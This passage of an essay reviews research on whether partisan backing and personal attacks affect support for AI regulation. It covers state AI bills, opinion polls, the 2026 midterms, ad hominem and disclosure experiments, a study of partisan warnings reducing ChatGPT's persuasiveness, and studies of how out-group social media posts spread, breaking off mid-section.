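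Existing work gives conflicting predictions about whether a Democratic label would make Republicans more or less likely to open a report on an AI bill. Arendt, Northup and colleagues (2023), in *Why we stopped listening to the other side*, let 827 Americans choose among political speeches in news items. When the party labels were prominent, Republicans strongly preferred speeches by Republicans, and Democrats preferred speeches by Democrats. When the labels were faint or absent, this preference shrank or disappeared. These findings suggest that a Democratic label would put Republicans off, whereas the trade experiment suggests that it could make them more curious. The results may differ because Arendt and colleagues offered people the other side's politicians, while Ma and Miles offered a range of sources on the subject. A news report about a Democratic AI bill features the other side's politicians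 but is also a source on the subject.

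## Has partisan backing cost AI regulation the other party's support?

There is little sign so far that partisan backing has cost AI regulation the other party's support. In late September 2026, while Democrats were campaigning against data centers and Trump was calling the dangers of AI a hoax, 54% of Republicans still said that AI was developing too quickly. But pollsters have worded their questions differently each time, so they could have missed a modest loss of Republican support. State legislatures passed some of the first American AI laws, and their records show more closely how a bill gains or loses a party's votes.

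### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examine AI regulations that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Some passed with votes from both parties and some did not. The difference, they argue, depends on four possible triggers:

- The problem definition is the harm that supporters say the bill will fix.
- The policy tool is what the bill makes people do, such as publishing a document or passing a test.
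- The stakeholders are the groups that testify and lobby.
- The policy area is the older subject that legislators connect with the bill, such as crime or insurance.

Some courts use software to estimate how likely defendants are to flee or commit another crime if released before trial. In 2019, Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored House Bill 118 to regulate these tools.

Supporters first defined the problem as racial bias. Another representative denied that the tools considered race, and a witness for Idaho's criminal defense lawyers said the existing bail system was the real injustice, while bias in software was only a theoretical one. Chaney then objected to the software's secrecy instead, because outsiders could not see how much weight it gave each factor. Legislators could agree with that without taking a position on race.

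The bill's requirements also changed. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued over whether anyone could provide that proof. The amended bill only opened the records behind the software to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

The main stakeholder was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which helped draft the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release more people without bail, so here an industry was asking Republicans for regulation.

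The debate over the bill came to be about government use of technology, though it could easily have become part of the usual fight about crime. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Chaney held up a cell phone and warned that people were getting used to technology that violates their rights.

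The original bill barely got out of committee, but it passed unanimously after legislators dropped the requirement that the software be unbiased. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement on AI was a "pseudo-consensus" of this kind. Republicans could accept a light rule as implicit approval of the use of AI, and Democrats as a first step toward a stricter rule.

Illinois lost some Republican support when it expanded its law on AI in hiring. The original 2019 law, which both parties supported, made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers who let AI alone decide whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though another Republican, Representative Wheeler, had argued for it in committee.

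Stricter regulation doesn't always lose Republican support. In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, after insurers had testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, some Republicans there voted for a tougher measure, a pause on purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. Six academics had testified, all in favor, and even the police chiefs' association wanted a pause.

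These cases suggest that a party can abandon an issue because the bills have changed, not only because the other party has adopted it. Several possible triggers changed at once in each case, so the cases can't show which matters most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any that failed because of partisanship.

They also surveyed state legislators in December 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They emailed 7,355 legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

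The agreement is less certain than the disagreement. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the sample could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more. A real gap of 15 points on whether to regulate now could easily have gone undetected. The disagreements were large enough to detect, and they existed years before Sacks and Anthropic started fighting.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

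Public opinion is similarly mixed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted in February and March. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the week before. The Washington Times (2026) reports party differences in the Axios Harris poll and a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

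| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| My opinion of AI has improved in the past year | 35% | 44% | The Washington Times |
| I trust the US to regulate AI well | 36% | 54% | The Washington Times |
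| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The first three rows show real gaps of 22 to 24 points, but majorities of both parties are on the same side in the first two. The last row has a gap of 65 points, which was still the smallest among the eight policy areas the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about. Because the question mentions Trump and Harris, many people probably answered by saying which of them they prefer.

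Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies have diverged. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times reports. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X moved in the same direction. Anthropic, which entered the poll only in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This may have deprived it of the extra Republican goodwill that its competitors enjoy, but that is a guess, since there is no earlier score to compare.

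The parties also divide when a poll question includes a downside of caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead over China.

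A Republican can consistently want more rules for AI, admire Nvidia and refuse to slow down if China would catch up. A survey question about "more regulation" doesn't include the trade-offs, and it lets each person imagine the rules they would like, just as "transparency" did in Idaho. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries, which the parties were already arguing about before AI came along.

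The party in power probably affects the answers too. Democrats may say the government does too little about AI partly because Trump runs it, and Republicans may trust the country to regulate AI well for the same reason. Under a Democratic president, the gap could shrink without anyone changing their mind about AI.

The two September polls in the table are also a rough test of Trump's influence, because both took place after his "hoax" post on September 14. He evidently hadn't convinced most Republicans that AI was moving at a comfortable speed. He may have convinced some, but without the same poll from early September, nobody can tell whether 54% was a fall from 60% or no change.

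Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue by then. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported in mid-September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. In Labow's figures two weeks later, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% Republicans, but 39% said neither party could do a good job.

### Who people think will win and lose

Some of the division predates the recent campaigns. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers.

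*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers do their jobs, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. People with a more optimistic view preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

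The policies that substituters favor don't fit either American party. Democrats are more likely to favor the taxes and regulation, and Republicans the limits on immigration. A politician from either party could therefore appeal to the fear of replacement by proposing the policies their own party favors. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues nevertheless found that these beliefs already matched people's political preferences, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

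YouGov carried out the survey in November 2023, long before Trump's posts or the midterm campaign, so those can't have caused the match. Dolan suggests that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views, but a single survey can't show whether that happened here, whether people chose leaders who already shared their views, or whether a third factor affected both.

Occupation is one possible third factor. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed this to the kinds of jobs people have there rather than to ideology. *The Politics of AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but the difference became insignificant after adjusting for education. The same adjustments did not explain the partisan difference in fear of losing a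 job to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that fear in 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans. The parties may therefore divide next over jobs. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects Democrats to campaign against AI and big technology companies over lost jobs, while Republicans defend the economic record.

### The dispute over partisan allies

Many people who campaign for AI safety want to keep it out of party politics, and they cite climate change as a warning. American environmentalism had support in both parties in the 1980s. The movement then allied itself with Al Gore and other Democrats without also courting rising Republicans. It backed an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and its defeat on both helped its opponents organize. Partisanship made laws harder to pass without making the cause more popular, and each new president could reverse the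 last one's executive orders.

Climate policy became partisan even though its message, protecting the planet for everyone's children, was universal. The policy threatened particular industries, which spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and its remedies were regulation, treaties and limits on industry, which the left already liked. AI safety has similar remedies and similarly rich opponents. Advocates who draw lessons from this history want champions in both parties and sponsors from both for every bill. They also want AI safety groups to stay out of unrelated arguments, such as those about housing or immigration, because each one gives people a new reason to think that AI safety belongs to the other side.

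This is a plausible account of one case, but other countries with the same science and similar remedies did not all divide along party lines. The industries' behavior may also have mattered more than the activists' choice of allies. If so, advocates of AI safety could be strictly bipartisan and still lose one party's support. The AI industry has so far acted differently from the oil industry in one respect, since the super PAC network Leading the Future has an arm for each party.

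Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, thinks the fear of partisan allies is mistaken. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted as garrison (2026), Lovely argues that when a politician takes up a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. Lovely's examples are:

- Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular.
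- Republican attacks on President Joe Biden's unpopular border policy didn't make him want a looser border.
- When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users on social media said they disliked him but agreed with him.

The first two examples are about leaders, who may back down when the other party attacks an unpopular policy. They don't show that a party's voters keep supporting a policy after the other party adopts it. The third is about voters, but people who post their agreement are not a representative sample of everyone who saw the message. Environmentalism is an awkward counterexample because it was popular too. But Lovely limits the claim to causes that are both popular and prominent, and environmental policy was often popular without being prominent.

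The experiments on party labels don't settle the matter either. Cohen's large effects support the fear, and Skytte's modest ones support Lovely.

Part of the disagreement is about whose mind has to change. Advocates who worry about repeating climate politics are thinking of Republican voters and legislators over many years. Lovely is thinking of Trump, who will probably be president for two more years and might be able to stop frontier AI development by himself. On that view, the aim is to make the issue so prominent that ignoring it becomes politically damaging, and many of the largest audiences belong to partisans. Lovely also wants more money for right-wing groups that worry about AI, so the two sides would agree about funding Republicans but disagree about whether prominent Democratic allies would undo the benefit.

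### What the midterms can and can't test

The November 2026 elections look at first like a victory for Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, the two AI populist groups that want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. By Gage's count, Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and every candidate the two groups targeted lost. Public First, the network funded largely by Anthropic, had tried a bipartisan approach. Four Democrats it backed won, but only one of the five Republicans Gage lists, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, did.

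The populists' record of "11 for 11" is less impressive than it sounds. It counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for their party, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat, but he is only one case.

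The industry's side did no better. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews's advertisements gave Graham a personal nickname, "Data Center Darline", but they also tied her to Trump and the cost of living, so her defeat was not a clear verdict on AI regulation. Neither was the June primary in New York, where Public First's candidate lost to another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety.

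Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning were boosters. Judging whether this hurt them requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar districts. If that share was also 13 in 15, being a booster made no difference.

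Candidates don't always share their supporters' positions on AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican who had called for slower AI development, received about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group, according to Gage, and lost in Michigan. His defeat could be seen as a loss for the industry or for Republican concern about AI, but it may have had little to do with either.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Polls support both views. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI drove the vote of only 1% of people, the lowest of any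 issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both figures may be right, because people can have several major factors but usually only one main reason for their vote.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presents the midterms as support for AI guardrails. The essay describes regulation as a Democratic cause, but Trahan has also worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a bill to regulate frontier AI. That bill has sponsors from both parties.

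An election can't isolate the effect of a partisan framing of AI regulation, because voters choose between whole candidates. Suppose a Republican who won by 6 points in 2024 lost by 2 in 2026, and the whole country moved 8 points toward the Democrats. The national swing would account for the defeat, whatever the candidate had said about AI. Campaigns and donors also choose where to spend, so the races with the most AI advertising differ from the others in many ways. And vote totals don't measure changes in Republican support for regulation. A Republican who favors mandatory testing may still vote for a Republican who opposes it, and someone who switched to the Democrats over grocery prices may have no opinion on testing.

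Local ballot measures avoid some of these problems because voters decide on a policy rather than a candidate. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 data center measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Other counts, with fewer measures, give 40 of 41. Margins that large in so many places almost certainly required votes from both parties.

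Yet data centers were the only AI subject that clearly divided members of Congress by party. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. This split among politicians had evidently not stopped Republican voters from opposing data centers near their homes, which is the best evidence from the midterms for Lovely's view.

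It comes from an unusually favorable case, though. Residents can see a data center and may expect it to raise their electricity bills, so a party label can't easily override their own reasons. Lundry calls the midterms an election about affordability rather than AI. Voters can't see testing rules for AI models in the same way, so a party label could matter more, as it did for the trade agreement Ma and Miles studied.

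## What does an attack on a person do to belief in that person's argument?

People who can't check a claim themselves often judge it by who makes it, so an attack on that person can reduce belief in the claim as much as an attack on the evidence. The best-known experiments on the subject found this effect, though they tested claims by scientists rather than AI companies. Accusations of fraud or a financial interest reduced belief, but accusations of incompetence had almost no effect. In most later studies, such accusations made people trust the person less, but results differ on whether people also stopped believing the claim.

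### Fraud, money and sloppiness

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, ran the same experiment twice, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read 24 short claims about science. Half were there only to disguise the study's purpose, and the other 12 were about medicine, energy or climate. Barnes and colleagues made up some of the subjects and picked others that few people would know, so that hardly anyone would already have an opinion.

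In one example, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants read only the claim, while others also read a sentence attacking Martinez, the research or both. Everyone then rated the claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose), after being told to judge whether it was true and not what they thought of the researcher. The table shows how many points each attack reduced support for the claims, with the effect in standard deviations in parentheses.

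| Attack | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Evidence and scientist | Martinez faked data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Past misconduct | Martinez faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid Martinez as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
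| Education | Martinez's university had a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in the field consider Martinez sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The attacks on education and sloppiness had no statistically significant effect in either group. The other four had moderate effects. For comparison, the meta-analysis *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* combined 18 experiments and found that cues such as the source of a post shift its credibility by about 0.31 standard deviations.

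Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out a scientist's consulting job reduced belief in a claim about as much as pointing out a missing control group. An attack over faked data in an unrelated paper did about as much damage as one over faked data in the research behind the claim. Adding a personal attack to an attack on the evidence made no measurable difference, perhaps because the first serious charge leaves little trust to lose. The researchers had expected the combined attack to do the most damage, followed by the attack on the evidence and then the purely personal attacks.

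Barnes and colleagues think the competence attacks failed because people care more about a scientist's honesty and intentions than about ability. The wording may also explain the failure. The misconduct sentences cited an official investigation and the conflict-of-interest sentence stated a fact about payments, but the two competence sentences only reported a bad reputation. Participants may have ignored this as gossip, and a documented history of botched calculations might have hurt Martinez as much as the consulting job did.

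The claim that personal attacks are "just as" effective as attacks on the evidence is also less precise than it sounds. With 199 adults in the study, the margin of error on the difference between two attacks is roughly 0.3 points. The conflict of interest could therefore have reduced belief about as much as the flaw in the evidence, or nearly twice as much.

If these results carry over to AI policy, Sacks's charge of regulatory capture should hurt Amodei's claims more than the remark about Harry Potter fan fiction hurts Yudkowsky's. However, participants had only the scientist's word to rely on. They saw no data on the foot powder and no reason why it might prevent cancer, so those who learned that Martinez faked data lost their only reason to believe the claim. Amodei's defense of SB 53 included reasons that readers can check in the text of the law, such as its exemption for smaller companies.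 The experiments tested claims backed only by a person's word, so they may overstate how much an attack reduces belief in an argument.

### Attacks from commenters and doubts about critics

In *Ad hominem attacks on scientists are just as likely to undermine public faith*, a summary for general readers, Barnes and colleagues asked for further studies with different materials and methods. The closest follow-up, Gierth and Bromme's *Attacking science on social media* (2020), did not find the same pattern. Its participants, mostly students in Germany, saw screenshots of Facebook posts about research on homeopathy, genetically modified food, refugee crime and childhood vaccination. A comment under each post dismissed the research on the grounds that the researchers were incompetent, that they had suspect motives, that their methods were unsuitable, or that the subject was too complex for simple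 claims. The first study had 144 participants. The second had 160 and presented the commenters as scientists.

Comments about motives produced the lowest ratings of the researchers' integrity in both studies, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. Ratings of their expertise barely differed. But the kind of comment, including whether it was about motives or incompetence, made no significant difference to whether people agreed with the research. Because every post had a hostile comment, Gierth and Bromme can't say whether all four kinds lowered agreement equally or none of them did.

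They suggest that their attacks were weaker because a stranger gave each one as an opinion, without details, whereas Barnes and colleagues presented theirs as fact. Attacks in politics usually fall between the two. Sacks, for example, was a senior official, but he was also a party to the dispute, and Amodei could answer him.

People's existing views predicted their reactions better than anything in the comments did. *Who is at risk of bias?* reports a similar pattern in reactions to research on quotas for women. People found both the researchers and their findings more believable when the findings matched their own position. Barnes and colleagues had deliberately avoided subjects people had opinions about. Many people have opinions about AI, so an attack on someone who warns about it may mostly persuade those who already disagreed.

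The charge also has to sound plausible for the subject. Participants agreed more readily with comments about motives when the research concerned vaccines or homeopathy than when it concerned modified food or refugees. Gierth and Bromme think this may reflect public debate in Germany about the power of drug companies.

People may trust a critic less when the critic has a financial interest. For *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues wrote 16 short news articles in which one expert made a scientific claim and another called it debatable. Some of the critics had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that makes weight-loss pills. A sample of 105 Australians rated these critics 3.96 out of 10 for trustworthiness, against 4.95 for critics without a vested interest.

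Yet the critic's interest had no significant effect on belief in the disputed claim among the Australians or in an international online sample of 110 people. It did raise belief among 105 psychology students, who rated their belief at 6.06 out of 10 when the critic had an interest and 5.67 when the critic had none. A company that exposes its critics' funding may therefore reduce trust in the critics without making its own claims more believable.

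The critic's competence mattered a good deal here, unlike in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues. Australians rated critics from the relevant field 5.52 for trustworthiness and critics from another field 3.39. In all three samples, people believed the original claim less when the critic came from the right field. People seem to care about competence when they are told a specific fact about it, such as a person's field, rather than told of a poor reputation. The vested interests were also easier to miss. In a check after each article, Australians correctly identified the critic's expertise about 14 times out of 16 and the conflict of interest about 12 times. An open accusation would be harder to overlook than an affiliation.

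There is less evidence on attacks against people who reject science. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025) randomly assigned 470 adults to five groups. Some watched an influencer reject medical research and then read comments that answered with facts, attacked the influencer personally, or did both. Participants tended to find the factual comments more informative and trustworthy, but the type of comment made no other difference. Most participants already thought well of science, so the influencer had little influence on them for the comments to reduce.

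### Hypocrisy and support for a policy

Only one of these studies measured support for a policy, and it tested a charge of hypocrisy. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked how much energy the speaker used at home. In one version, the speaker had a modest house and a low energy bill. In the other, the speaker had a large house and a high bill, and had not switched to green electricity.

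The thrifty speaker's credibility averaged 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the wasteful speaker's averaged 0.07. People were also more likely to support the policy when it came from the thrifty speaker, although a speaker's own energy use doesn't affect whether a carbon tax works. In a second study, speakers who had cut their energy use recovered much of the lost credibility.

Every version included a question about the speaker's home, so there was no baseline without one. Some of the gap may therefore be a reward for setting an example rather than a penalty for hypocrisy. The sample also leaned left, with about 40% calling themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 14% conservative or extremely conservative.

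This is the closest parallel to the complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. If the result carries over, the complaint would reduce support for the rules Anthropic recommends, even among people who share its worries. Some signatories of the November statement want stricter rules for AI companies, so persuading people that Anthropic is insincere could also reduce support for policies those signatories favor.

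### Conflicts that authors disclose

Research on disclosure is older and larger, partly because scientific journals require authors to state their financial interests. It usually finds a substantial loss of trust. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest*, gave hospital clinicians a description of a made-up antidepressant trial. Clinicians told that the lead investigator had several conflicts of interest rated the trial 31% less credible than those told there were none. They were also less likely to recommend the drug, although the estimate of the difference is very imprecise.

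The figure for economics is similar. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* describes research by a team that included Luigi Zingales, which found that disclosed conflicts reduced readers' trust in economics papers by an average of 30%. Both results are based on people's opinions of research they had little chance to examine.

People who had to examine the research closely reacted differently. In an experiment described in Lab Manager's *Study*, a journal told randomly chosen peer reviewers whether a manuscript's authors had declared a conflict of interest. Nearly a third of the manuscripts had one. Of the reviewers who were told, 78% said they had read and understood the information, and most agreed that conflicts of interest are important. But their recommendations did not differ from those of reviewers who were not told.

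One explanation is that reviewers had the whole paper and the training to judge it, so they didn't need to rely on who wrote it. If so, attacks on a person should do less damage when the audience can examine that person's argument. But reviewers may also be used to routine disclosures, or not know how much to adjust for them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The clarity of the disclosure also matters. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) argues that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear. Outside the laboratory, a reader of a newspaper essay on AI may never notice the line about the author's employer.

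*The paradox of disclosure* describes cases in which disclosure increases trust because people take it as a sign of expertise. In other cases, people trust an adviser less but feel social pressure to follow the advice anyway. An AI executive who discloses a stake in a bill might therefore lose less trust than one whose opponent reveals it, but none of these studies compares the two.

### A chatbot accused of favoring the other party

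Most of these studies gave the person under attack at most a few sentences to make a case. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) let the source answer the participant. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream economists disagree with, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT and had three turns to reply. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

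Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly divided the participants into four groups:

- The first group saw no warning.
- The second read that AI systems can have biases despite their developers' efforts to reduce them.
- The third read a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's side.
- The fourth read a strong warning, which added information about Sam Altman's politics.

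In the strong version, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and they saw a photo of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized their party, and they saw a photo of Altman with Trump. All of this was true, so choosing which facts to show was enough to make Altman look like a supporter of either party.

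Without a warning, the conversation with the chatbot lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The light warning reduced this effect by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%), to 0.93 points, and the strong warning reduced it by 28% (16% to 40%), to 0.86 points. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% with the strong warning.

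The general notice about bias had almost no effect. People evidently minded hearing that the chatbot leaned toward the other party, but not that it might be wrong. Even with the strong warning, the chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, perhaps because they had heard complaints about "woke AI". But the warnings worked about equally well on both parties.

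Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that messages persuaded people just as well when their own party's leader disagreed, which may seem to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. But Tappin, Berinsky and Rand told participants where a leader stood on the issue, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that the messenger was on the other side. Together the results suggest that an argument loses less of its persuasiveness when people learn that their party disagrees with it than when they learn that the other party is making it.

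The experiment provides less evidence about personal attacks. The material on Altman increased the loss by only 0.07 points, well within the margin of error, so most of the effect may have come from the claim about training data, which concerns a product rather than a person. The material on Altman was also partisan. It showed which politicians he had supported, not that he was dishonest or stood to gain from the economists' view. To isolate the effect of a personal attack, researchers would have to describe a financial stake or a broken promise without mentioning political parties.

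### Arguing more and changing less

DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked at how people resisted the chatbot. Participants who used the warning as a shortcut should dismiss the chatbot in a few words, while those engaged in motivated reasoning should look for counterarguments.

DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the participants' words and had another AI model compare the transcripts in pairs, judging which person was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. They calculated a score for each person from about 30 comparisons per transcript. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than those who had read no warning. The researchers found little sign that either warning made people withdraw or become more dismissive.

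This fits motivated reasoning better than simple dismissal. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* similarly found that people wrote comments discrediting research that threatened a group they identified with. In both cases, people put effort into resisting a message they could have ignored.

But other results fit motivated reasoning less well. If people were defending their party, the warnings should have had the largest effect on strong partisans, on people who intensely disliked the other party, and on beliefs that matched their own party's position. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in any of these comparisons, though their experiment was designed to detect the overall effect and could have missed moderate differences between groups. They also report more arguing only after the strong warning. The light warning reduced persuasion almost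 as much, so something other than arguing must explain much of its effect.

Arguing more may reflect caution rather than bias. A fair-minded person who hears that a chatbot may be slanted has a reason to challenge it, just as a buyer has a reason to ask more questions after learning that a salesperson works on commission. Counting arguments can't separate this caution from party loyalty. A better test would be whether warned participants accept strong evidence and reject weak evidence as well as unwarned participants do. Someone defending a party would likely resist even a figure they could check, which would likely persuade someone who was merely cautious.

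The arguments may also have changed the conversation. ChatGPT responds to what people write, so those who argued more got different replies from those who agreed. An essay or a speech doesn't change in response to objections, so a similar warning on an AI policy essay could have a larger or smaller effect.

After the conversation, people who had read the strong warning rated the chatbot as less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. Although the warning had made them work harder during the conversation, it also made them less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. This willingness was only a stated intention, and nobody in the experiment had the option of skipping the first conversation.

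The topics were economic, and the company that makes ChatGPT had no obvious stake in whether rent control works. It would have a stake in an argument about mandatory tests for AI models, because it would have to follow the rules. A warning about ChatGPT could then combine the partisan charge with the kind of financial charge that damaged Dr. Martinez. Barnes and colleagues found that a second serious charge added little to the first, but neither of their charges involved a political party.

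## Do attacks drive attention away from an argument or towards it?

Attacks often attract attention, but most of it seems to go to the people fighting, and there is little evidence that it reaches the argument. In an experiment, ChatGPT users argued more after a partisan warning, but they had already agreed to have a conversation. Elsewhere, people can enjoy the insult without engaging with the argument.

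Suppose a senator posts that the sponsor of an AI testing bill is a puppet of Anthropic. If the post spreads widely, the senator gets a bigger audience and voters may learn the sponsor's name, but they may still not find out which AI models the bill covers. Share counts measure attention to the senator's post, and name recognition measures attention to the sponsor. To measure attention to the bill, researchers would have to ask people what is in it.

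### Posts about the other party

On social media, posts that mention the other party spread further than posts that mention one's own. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post, they counted the words that referred to the other side, such as "leftist" or "Amy Klobuchar" in a Republican's post.

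Each word about the other side was associated with about 67% more shares, after adjusting for the account's follower count and some features of the post. Words about the poster's own side made no significant difference overall, and each word expressing negative emotion was associated with only about 14% more shares. The pattern was stronger for members of Congress than for news outlets. Posts about the other side also drew many more "angry" reactions.

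Not all of these posts were attacks. One of the most popular posts from liberal outlets announced that the House had impeached Trump, which counted as a post about the other side because it named him. People would have shared that news however the outlet had worded it. Rathje and colleagues got a similar result when they counted only group names such as "leftist", so mentions of famous politicians don't explain the whole pattern. But they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they couldn't see who shared the posts or how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

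Later work supports part of this. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) compared 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and found that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to the negative ones. But *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) found that expressions of solidarity with one's own group drew engagement too.

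### Clicks on negative headlines

Headline tests are better evidence on whether people open an article, because they hold the story constant. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and recorded their clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

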